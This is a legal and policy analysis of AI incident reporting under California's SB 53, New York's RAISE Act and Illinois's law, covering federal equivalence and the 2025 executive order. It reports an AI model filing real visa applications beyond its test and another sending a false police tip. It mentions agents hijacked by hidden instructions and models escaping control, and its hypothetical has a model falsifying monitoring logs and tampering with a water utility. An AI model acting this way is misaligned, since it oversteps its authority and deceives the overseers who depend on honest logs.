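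The exception does not cover reports made to states. A developer whose model weights were stolen and then used to injure someone would have to report to CISA within 72 hours and to OES within 15 days, and filing one report would not excuse it from filing the other. A future federal AI rule could let one report satisfy its own requirement and both of these if it required reporting within about 72 hours, the receiving agency shared the report with CISA, and OES designated the rule.

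CIRCIA also bars a state from using information obtained solely through a CIRCIA report to regulate the company that filed it, unless the state expressly lets companies use those reports to meet its own requirements. A designation by OES would probably fit that exception. Without a designation, California could receive a CIRCIA report from a federal official and still be unable to use it to act against the company.

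### The October 2026 practices for AI agents

The closest thing to a federal AI incident standard is a set of voluntary practices published in mid-October by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA. The practices cover how companies should prepare for and respond to incidents while training and evaluating advanced AI agents.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains the distinction on which the practices rest. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target. In a "control incident", the AI system is the source: an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator set. This counts as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. CISA's earlier work treated AI systems as targets. At a 2024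 exercise with more than 50 experts, according to SecurityWeek, it concentrated on incidents that jeopardize an AI system or the systems and data connected to it.

In Hoefer's example of a control incident, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the model does not appear to have deceived its developer. The practices also cover near misses, which California's duty does not.

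In other respects the practices are narrower than SB 53. They concern training and evaluation, so they do not clearly apply to models that customers are already using, where many injuries would occur. They also exclude incidents caused primarily by an adversary, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in text that the agent reads. If a criminal tricked an agent into poisoning a water supply, that might be a critical safety incident under SB 53 but not a control incident under the practices. Theft of a model would be a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident.

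The practices would probably pass the purpose condition, since SB 53 treats a model's escape from its developer's control as one source of catastrophic risk. California also accepts guidance, so their form is not an obstacle. However, the channels they create for sharing information with the three agencies don't set a reporting deadline, and a company that never uses them may still have followed the guidance. To call the practices equivalent, OES would need to find a clear instruction to report within something close to 15 days.

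Deadlines also depend on when the clock starts. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. A rule like SB 53's would have allowed most of that delay because its clock starts at discovery. A federal standard that counted from the event would be stricter if its deadline was short.

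### An instruction without a standard

The administration has also simply told companies to report incidents. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, to coordinate federal AI policy. In October it said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

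"Immediately" is stricter than 15 days on its face. But the Force did not define an incident and had not yet designed the process for reporting one, so OES would have good reason to reject the text as too vague. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article, also points out that the Force is not a regulator.

More precise rules may follow. Emil Michael, the Force's vice chair and the Pentagon's technology chief, discussed progress on national incident reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A week earlier, he promised that the Force would publish all the laws that already apply to AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list could be useful to companies, but it would not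 create a reporting standard that those laws lack.

### Is the White House Accord a guidance document?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to monitoring their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Each also agreed to set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to receive the findings. In early December they promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

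A voluntary accord could in theory qualify, because SB 53 does not define "guidance document" and its clause allows voluntary standards. The Accord has some claim to be federal, since the President signed it and the White House published it. Parts of it also address the industry at large. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage on the internal controls that "every company" training and deploying frontier models should have.

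The Accord does not seem to fit the usual meaning of "guidance document". Since 2007 the White House budget office has defined the term essentially as an agency's statement of general applicability on a policy or legal question. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the Accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and companies joined it as parties. It looks more like a shared promise than government advice to an industry. A court told to construe SB 53 liberally might still accept it as a guidance document, but that would stretch the term.

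The Accord's content is a much bigger problem. As Delo observes, it does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. Its reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so a signatory could keep every promise and never tell any government about a fatal incident. Even if "guidance document" were read generously enough to include the Accord, OES would have no reporting standard to compare with California's.

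The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Even if those standards came to include incident reporting, they would be the companies' own rules until a federal body adopted them.

### Testing agreements and pre-release review

CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, works through agreements with individual developers. In August 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The administration has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

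These agreements help the government find dangerous abilities in a model, which is different from learning that something has gone wrong. A contract with one company is also not clearly a guidance document. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a May 2026 presentation by NIST and CAISI staff, was still "sketching the problem space" for federal work on AI incidents.

CAISI would also be a weak recipient for such reports now. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast. Former officials told the AP that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to the White House.

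An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review of frontier models before release, with about a month of government access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A review before release does not cover accidents that happen afterward. The framework behind the review was also unpublished in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. California's rulemaking rules require any outside document incorporated into a regulation to be available to the affected public. Developers could not be expected to follow an unpublished standard, and nobody could comment on whether it was good enough.

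### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The federal government came closer to a mandatory reporting system for frontier developers in 2024. Acting under President Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report to it every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold SB 53 later used. The reports would have covered training plans, safety test results and measures to protect the model's weights, and Commerce could have asked follow-up questions.

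Commerce's proposal would still have failed California's test because it called for quarterly reports on companies' plans, not reports of incidents. An accident early in a quarter could have gone unreported for months, or altogether. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026), before Commerce had made the proposal final. The Defense Production Act, on which Commerce relied, remains in force, so a later administration could try again.

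### What it would take to qualify

SB 53 allows OES to designate federal texts "that meet all of the following conditions", and the natural reading is that each text must meet them by itself, so OES probably could not combine several texts to pass the test. CIRCIA covers the theft of model weights, and the October practices cover agents that break their operators' limits. Together they would reach more of California's definition than either does alone, but they would still miss a customer who uses a model to make a weapon.

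Neither the FRONTIER Act's proposed reporting duty nor the reporting standard that the Federal Communications Commission might adopt is in force. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out. SB 53 already removes that choice in California for serious enough incidents, but no federal text yet does so.

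Revising the October practices is probably the shortest route to a federal standard that OES could designate, because it would not require an act of Congress. The agencies would have to extend the practices to models in use, cover theft and misuse, and add a deadline of around 15 days and a quick warning when lives are at risk. Michael's work on reporting protocols could produce something similar.

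Companies might hesitate to use it. Officials at the November meeting urged agencies to limit liability over cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting. That limit would not bind California, which could still treat a missed federal deadline as a violation of SB 53.

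## New York and Illinois, and one incident reported in three states

New York and Illinois have both enacted federal-equivalence clauses whose wording closely follows California's, in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Some of Illinois's duties for large developers begin only in 2028, but its incident reporting section has no later start date, so developers must report from January 2027.

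The two laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's, but their ordinary reporting deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days.

### New York keeps a copy

Developers will report to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended the RAISE Act, the office "may adopt regulations designating one or more federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents". The conditions for designation match California's, as does the procedure, in which a developer declares its intent to use the federal standard and must then meet it.

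Unlike California, New York requires a developer using the federal route to send the office copies of its federal incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". California's drafters could have chosen something close to this middle course. The office can also count these incidents in its annual summary, due from 2028, so the total would not fall merely because companies had switched to the federal route.

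The copying rule also makes enforcement easier. New York can fine a large developer that fails to transmit "a compliant document" the act requires, and failing to send the copy fits that description. California's Attorney General would have to argue that a report owed to a federal office counts as such a document.

A developer following voluntary guidance might dispute the duty to copy, because it covers reports "required by" the federal standard and guidance ordinarily requires nothing. The office would have a good argument that the guidance is mandatory for a developer that has opted in, because failing to follow it then violates New York law. A sentence in the designating regulation would remove the doubt.

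New York's equivalence clause replaces only the subdivision that sets the deadlines. The office may consider further reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". If it adopts them, a developer could meet a federal standard and still have to send New York a follow-up report.

### Illinois offers more relief on harder terms

Section 17 ("Interoperability") of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security "shall designate on its website" at least one federal text that meets four conditions, along with a process for developers to declare that they will follow it. California and New York leave designation to their agencies' discretion. A developer that could point to a qualifying federal standard would therefore have a stronger case in Illinois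 for asking a court to make the agency designate it.

No federal text qualifies under the Illinois law yet, because none passes California's test and the Illinois conditions are harder to meet. A federal text must address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent to this Act", and it must require large developers to undergo independent audits that cover both incident reporting and risk assessment. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check compliance with a different section, on safety frameworks and transparency, so the federal standard would have to go further than the state's own audit rule on this point.

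A developer that met such a standard could gain much more in Illinois than in California or New York, because Illinois would deem it "in compliance with this Act" to the extent that it met the federal standard. Read literally, that clause would free the developer from the state's rules on published frameworks and even on whistleblowers. A court would more likely limit the relief to subjects the federal standard covers, since a document about reports and audits would be an odd basis for removing employee protections. Even on that reading, Illinois comes closer than California did to granting OpenAI's 2025 request that federal commitments satisfy state requirements generally.

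Illinois does not require a copy of the federal report, so, like California, it could miss an incident that a developer had properly reported to the federal government.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
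| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Receiving office | OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who designates a federal standard | OES may, by regulation | The office may, by regulation | The agency "shall", on its website, in consultation with the Attorney General |
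| What the developer declares | Intent to comply through the federal standard | The same | The same, using a process on the agency's website |
| Copy of the federal report to the state | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
| If the federal standard weakens | OES must revoke the designation | The office must revoke the designation | The agency must update its website guidance |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

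The Illinois agency could probably react fastest to a weakened federal standard, because changing a web page takes less time than repealing a regulation. But the legal effect of the change is less certain. In New York, a developer's protection lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, while the Illinois act mentions only the developer's withdrawal. A company could therefore argue that it was still protected after the agency removed the federal standard from its website. The agency could reply that the clause protects only developers that follow a designated standard, and that this standard was no longer designated. The agency's reading fits the text better, although the legislature could have avoided the argument by copying New York's wording.

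### One incident and three clocks

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at Alder, the hypothetical developer, establish that one of its models has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. They conclude that this is a critical safety incident. Nobody is in immediate danger, no state has designated a federal standard, and no federal reporting rule applies.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Alder's model meets this condition because Alder sells it in all three states. If Alder used the model only at its California offices, the act would not apply. The Illinois act has no similar limit, so constitutional limits on state power would determine whether its duty could apply to a model with no connection to Illinois. This question may seldom arise, since Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*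 (2026), expects advanced developers to operate in all three states and nationwide.

Alder must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and to California by Tuesday 16 March. The Illinois report goes to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so the three reports go to four offices. Alder could use one short document for all three, because the states require the same four items.

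In practice, Alder's compliance team would work to the Thursday deadline. California's longer period would let it send OES a fuller account, but New York and Illinois also allow a developer to amend its first report. If Alder used all the time each state allows, OES would learn of the incident 12 days after the other two states.

Alder would have a harder time deciding when the clocks had started. Suppose its engineers had noticed the altered logs at 9 a.m. on Friday 26 February and already had enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred. The Illinois deadline would then expire on Monday morning, just as they confirmed the incident. The New York text allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from learning such facts, but doesn't specify which governs. The safer course is to count from Friday. Alder could argue that Monday's determination gave it until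 Thursday, but that reading would leave the second trigger with almost no effect, because a company could hardly determine that an incident had occurred without first having grounds to believe it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* mentions only the determination, so a company relying on its summary could miss the earlier deadline.

An emergency would probably add little duplication. If Alder discovered at noon on Tuesday that the model was also tampering with a California water utility, it would have until noon on Wednesday to warn an appropriate authority. Each of the three laws requires disclosure to "an authority", so one call to the county sheriff would probably satisfy them all. If the model were also interfering with a hospital in Illinois, Alder would have to consider whether the sheriff was still the appropriate authority for the whole incident.

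After that call, Alder would clearly still have to send Illinois a 72-hour report, because the Illinois act sets out the two duties separately. New York makes its 72-hour rule "subject to" the emergency rule, so, as in California, it is unclear whether a warning to the police is enough.

### A federal standard that only California accepts

Now suppose a federal rule requires Alder to report the incident to a federal office within 10 days, by 11 March, and does not preempt state law. The table gives Alder's deadlines for the original incident, without the emergency. In the last two rows, Alder has declared to OES that it will use the federal standard.

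| Situation | New York | Illinois | Federal office | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal rule | 4 March | 4 March | – | 16 March |
| Binding federal rule, no designation | 4 March | 4 March | 11 March | 16 March |
| Binding federal rule, designated in California | 4 March | 4 March | 11 March | Nothing due |
| Voluntary federal guidance with the same deadline, designated in California | 4 March | 4 March | 11 March | Nothing due |

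When the federal rule is binding, California's designation cuts Alder's reports from four to three. The report it removes has the latest deadline and would nearly duplicate what Alder had already sent to New York and Illinois. When the federal standard is voluntary, Alder would file three reports with or without designation, because opting in would only replace the report to OES with one to the federal office.

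The savings are small because a federal deadline that satisfies California may be far too long for the other two states. A ten-day federal deadline is shorter than California's 15 days but more than three times the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois, so those two states could hardly call it substantially equivalent. A federal standard would need a deadline of about three days to work in all three. If it also included the audits that Illinois wants, and all three states designated it, Alder could send one report to the federal office and a copy to New York. If it had no audit requirement, Alder would still have to report to Illinois separately.

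California would give up its own report in exchange for the small saving. It might still learn of the incident from New York, whose office may share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase that seems broad enough to include OES. Illinois may share reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which most naturally means Illinois agencies. OES could therefore end up asking a New York financial regulator about an incident at a California company.

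### Repetition more than conflict

The three laws set different deadlines, but a developer can comply with all of them by sending the same report to every office within 72 hours. No state forbids a developer from reporting early or telling another state.

The three states have essentially the same rules on which events qualify as incidents, what a report must contain and whom a company must warn in an emergency. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words. California's deadline for ordinary reports differs from the other two states', and each state has companies send reports to different offices. On reporting mechanics, the evidence supports Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the laws as "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*,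 similarly put more weight on the convergence of the New York and California laws than on their "minor but meaningful" differences.

Reporting the same incident in three states is still a burden, though the paperwork is probably the smaller part of it. All three acts make their duties cumulative with those under other laws, so one missed report can lead to three penalties, totaling up to $3 million for a large developer with no earlier violations. A lawyer would also have to check three sets of rules before each filing. Opponents of state AI laws can fairly call this duplication, but calling the reporting duties contradictory would overstate their case in both the constitutional and the policy debates.

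The laws could still diverge. If California widened its definition to cover losses of control that injure nobody, as Newsom has recommended, Alder would have to report some events there that New York and Illinois would not require. New York's office could add its own requirements by regulation. Three agencies would also judge separately whether a federal standard was good enough, and they could disagree about the same text.

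Federal contracts could create a real conflict sooner, because the reporting provisions in New York and Illinois lack SB 53's exception for such contracts. If a Defense Department contract barred Alder from disclosing a malfunction to anyone else, Alder would have to break either the contract or those two states' laws, unless a court held that federal law displaced their reporting duties.

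## What the December 2025 executive order set in motion

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one told federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants, consider federal standards and draft a bill for Congress. A year later, none of this had displaced a state incident reporting duty, and much of the work was late or unfinished.

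A draft of the order leaked in November 2025, and LawAI, a legal research institute, found the final version very similar in substance. In the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complains that state AI laws create a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups, that some force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The only state law he singles out is Colorado's, on "algorithmic discrimination".

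Some of these complaints apply to incident reporting better than others. SB 53 does not control what a model may say, so the complaint about bias does not apply to it. The complaint about start-ups is weak, because few of them train frontier models and SB 53 fines only large developers. The other complaints are more relevant, because three states now impose their own reporting duties and SB 53's definition of an incident has no geographical limit.

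| Part of the order | Due | Done by early December 2026 | Could it affect incident reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force (section 3) | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; no known suit in its own name | Yes, if it sued over a reporting duty |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws (section 4) | 11 March 2026 | No sign of publication | Yes, its test covers some laws that make developers "disclose or report" |
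| Notice on broadband funds (section 5(a)) | 11 March 2026 | A September notice on network construction only | Indirectly, if the list named a reporting law |
| Conditions on other grants (section 5(b)) | No date | No money reported withheld as of June | Indirectly, if a state promised not to enforce its law |
| Recommendation to Congress (section 8) | No date | White House framework published on 20 March | Yes, reporting is not among the protected subjects |

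The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal AI reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

### The Task Force and its grounds for suing

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force one day before the deadline. Her memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), makes her or her designee the chair and draws members from several offices, including the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office. The Task Force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, but the memorandum names no state law.

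The order gives the Task Force three grounds for challenging a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. The third is broad enough to include a free speech claim. But a court would not strike down a state law merely because it conflicts with the administration's policy, so the Task Force would need an argument based on the Constitution or a federal statute or regulation. Existing regulations provide little basis for challenging SB 53, because none sets up a federal reporting scheme for AI like the one for tankers in *Locke*.

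### A list that never seems to have appeared

Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, as well as laws to refer to the Task Force. The order does not define "onerous", but it requires the evaluation to identify, at minimum, laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the Constitution.

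The disclosure test is the part of the order closest to incident reporting. SB 53 compels developers to report information, but it would meet the test only if it did so unconstitutionally. Commerce cannot settle that question, although the word "may" in the test would let it list a law it only suspects is unconstitutional. The test sets only a minimum, so Commerce could also list SB 53 simply by judging it onerous.

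A listing could cause California to lose federal money and face a referral to the Task Force, but it would not change a developer's obligations to the state. Publication would also start the 90-day period in which the FCC must open its proceeding.

There is no good evidence that Commerce published the list. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the instruction to draw up a list but reported no result. In September, Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that the government still had to specify which states would lose broadband money over "onerous" AI laws. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws without mentioning a list.

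None of these reports states outright that the list does not exist, but a federal document condemning particular states' laws would have been big news for all three. An unofficial online wiki describes a list dated 11 March that names SB 53, but no official publication or news coverage supports the claim. The better-founded references to SB 53 are predictions. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), a legal analysis of the order's deadlines, included SB 53 among the laws that Commerce might examine, along with New York's RAISE Act and a California law on disclosing training data.

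### Broadband money that every state is waiting for

The order's main financial threat is to funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. About $21 billion remains after states planned their construction projects, and states hoped to spend much of it on "non-deployment" uses, such as training workers and helping people use telehealth.

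Section 5(a) required Commerce to make states with listed AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". This did not apply to construction funds. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, has approved the construction plans of all 56 states and territories, including California, New York and Illinois.

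The notice setting the new conditions was due on 11 March. StateScoop (2026) reported that, a few days before the expected release, NTIA postponed its guidance on the remaining money, citing "an extraordinary level of interest and feedback". In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators to expect it within a couple of months. In late June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised a House subcommittee that it would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

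NTIA issued a notice on 3 September, but only to pay for connections to homes and businesses that earlier bidding had missed. It left other uses of the money to later guidance, which the agency said the next day was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). The new bidding round began in November and should take about nine months (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). Because the round draws on the same $21 billion, its cost will affect how much is left for other uses.

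No state therefore appears to have lost broadband money because of its AI law. The delay has affected states whether or not they regulate AI. New Hampshire, for example, has nearly $200 million waiting for non-deployment work, more than ten times what it received for construction, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). In September, New Hampshire Senator Jeanne Shaheen and Republican Senator Susan Collins of Maine led a letter urging Commerce to release the guidance.

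### Could a grant condition survive in court?

Congress created BEAD, so the administration has limited room to add its own conditions. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, made this point in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) and called the order's approach a collection of "faulty legal theories".

A case from Trump's first term supports him. In 2017 Trump ordered officials to deny federal grants to cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) that the President could not withhold the money without authority from Congress. The court ruled this way even though the order required officials to act consistently with law, so the similar wording in section 5 might not protect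 a BEAD condition either.

The administration has a better argument this time because the broadband statute gives NTIA some say over how states use leftover money, but it would still have to connect AI laws to broadband. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, partly because the condition served a purpose of the funding, safe interstate travel. Section 5(a) requires the BEAD notice to explain how a fragmented set of state AI laws threatens broadband networks and the AI applications that rely on them. That would be hard to show for SB 53, since whether Alder must report a deceptive model to OES has little bearing on whether a rural county gets fiber.

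Section 5(b) reaches further, to discretionary grants across the government. It requires agencies to consider whether they may fund only states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasts. Under such an agreement, SB 53 would remain law and OES could still receive reports, but a developer that did not report would face no fine until the grant ended.

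A California agency seeking a grant probably could not make that promise, because only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties and voters elect the Attorney General separately from the Governor. The Associated Press found in June that the White House had given no sign of withholding money under the order. That finding is now six months old, and a condition in the terms of a single grant could have gone unnoticed.

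### What the recommendation to Congress had to spare

Section 8 asked two of Trump's advisers to prepare a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, and the White House published a legislative framework in March. The order barred the recommendation from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on most matters of AI computing and data center infrastructure, or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Incident reporting is not among these exceptions, though the order left room to add other topics.

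The exceptions limit only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. Section 3 does not prevent the Task Force from suing over a child safety law, although the Associated Press reported that the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

The Justice Department has challenged one state AI law in court, by joining a company's lawsuit. Colorado's SB24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Developers also had to disclose information about those risks to the state's Attorney General. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

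Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April in the federal district court in Colorado to block the state's AI Act. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) sets out the four claims. xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by pressing it to change the output of Grok, its language model, and by compelling it to disclose how it reduces bias. It also argued that the law regulated development outside Colorado, although xAI has no offices in the state, and that terms such as "high-risk" were unconstitutionally vague. Finally, it claimed that the law denied equal protection by restricting unintended disparities between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

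On 24 April, the Justice Department (2026) asked to intervene as a party in the case, making only the equal protection argument. The court granted the request, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department's announcement quoted the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but did not mention the Task Force. The Civil Division is represented on the Task Force, so Task Force members may have worked on the case, but the public record does not show that they did.

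The department's equal protection claim would not work against SB 53's incident reporting requirement, because a duty to report a dangerous malfunction does not treat people differently by race or sex. xAI's arguments about compelled disclosure and out-of-state conduct could be adapted to SB 53, but the department did not make them.

Federal law may partly explain this. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General intervene in equal protection cases about race, sex and certain other characteristics that she certifies are of general public importance. It gives her no such right in cases about speech or interstate commerce. The narrow claim is therefore weak evidence of what the department thinks of the other claims.

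On 14 May, before any court ruled on either complaint, Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on notice to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The order and the suits may have added pressure on Colorado, but they did not start the rewrite. The state had delayed the original law in August 2025, and a working group convened by Polis proposed amendments three weeks before xAI sued.

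How the case ended is less clear. A challenge to a repealed law usually becomes moot because a court has nothing left to block. xAI's original claims therefore probably ended with the repeal, though the company could have tried to amend its complaint to challenge the new law. Either way, the suits had produced no ruling on the 2024 law that a court considering SB 53 could follow.

### The White House letter on Utah's bill

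The administration's clearest action against a state incident reporting duty was in Utah, where it sent a letter rather than filing a lawsuit. HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of large frontier models to report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also called for published safety and child protection plans, risk assessments and whistleblower protections. A House committee approved the bill in late January.

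On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Roll Call, which obtained the one-page memo, noted that it gave no legal justification. The memo shows that the White House would oppose a package much like SB 53 even in a Republican state, and even when the bill included child protection plans. Because the office objected to the bill as a whole, the memo does not show that reporting was the problem.

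Fiefia later withdrew the bill. The order of events suggests that the White House memo mattered but does not prove it, since bills fail for many reasons. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. Although he sponsored state incident reporting, Fiefia said at the panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud.

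### Why there is no federal suit against SB 53

News coverage checked on 4 December 2026 showed no federal court suit against SB 53 by the Justice Department or a developer. A Justice Department suit over California's best-known AI law would be widely reported, so the lack of coverage is good evidence that none exists, although a complaint filed in the previous few days might not have been reported yet.

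Mondaq's March analysis said the Task Force had filed nothing partly because, under the order, Commerce would first identify laws for referral. This is only a limited explanation, because Section 3 lets the Task Force challenge state laws "including, if appropriate," those on the Commerce list, so it does not have to wait. The Justice Department also joined the Colorado case without any sign of a list.

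The lack of private plaintiffs probably matters more. In Colorado, a company had already sued and the department added its own complaint. No developer has brought a similar suit in California for the department to join. The companies may see little reason to sue, because the reporting duty has required little of them so far. According to California officials, even the July attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold. The duty's limited demands would also make it harder for a challenger to prove that it is a serious burden.

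The government would have a harder time suing alone. A preemption claim would have little legal basis, and a free speech claim would normally belong to the developers that must file the reports, so the government would have to persuade a court that it could assert their rights.

The administration's support for incident reporting does not legally prevent it from challenging state reporting laws. The Super Intelligence Force's October demand that developers disclose incidents "immediately" would make it awkward to argue that reporting is pointless, but the government could still claim that only federal officials should receive the reports.

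The order sets no deadline for the Task Force to sue, so it could still challenge SB 53. Suing may also become easier after 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois duties take effect, because a plaintiff could then point to three state reporting deadlines for the same incident instead of only California's.

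## Whether federal agencies can override state reporting without an act of Congress

The December 2025 executive order left SB 53 in force because a president's policy preference is not law that binds the states. Federal agencies can displace state law only with power that Congress has given them. The order relies mainly on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and neither has obvious authority over a developer's duty to report an incident to California.

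### Why the order displaces nothing by itself

*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) concerned three unauthorized immigrants whom Kansas had convicted of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took jobs. The defendants argued that federal immigration law left such cases to federal officials. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". By the same reasoning, the Justice Department's wish for a single national AI policy does not override a state reporting law.

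*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) adds a second limit. New Jersey challenged a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that a federal provision preempts state law only if it rests on a power the Constitution gives Congress and regulates private actors. A command to state legislatures does not regulate private actors, so it cannot preempt state law. Congress could give developers a federal right to be free of state reporting rules, but it could not order California to repeal SB 53.

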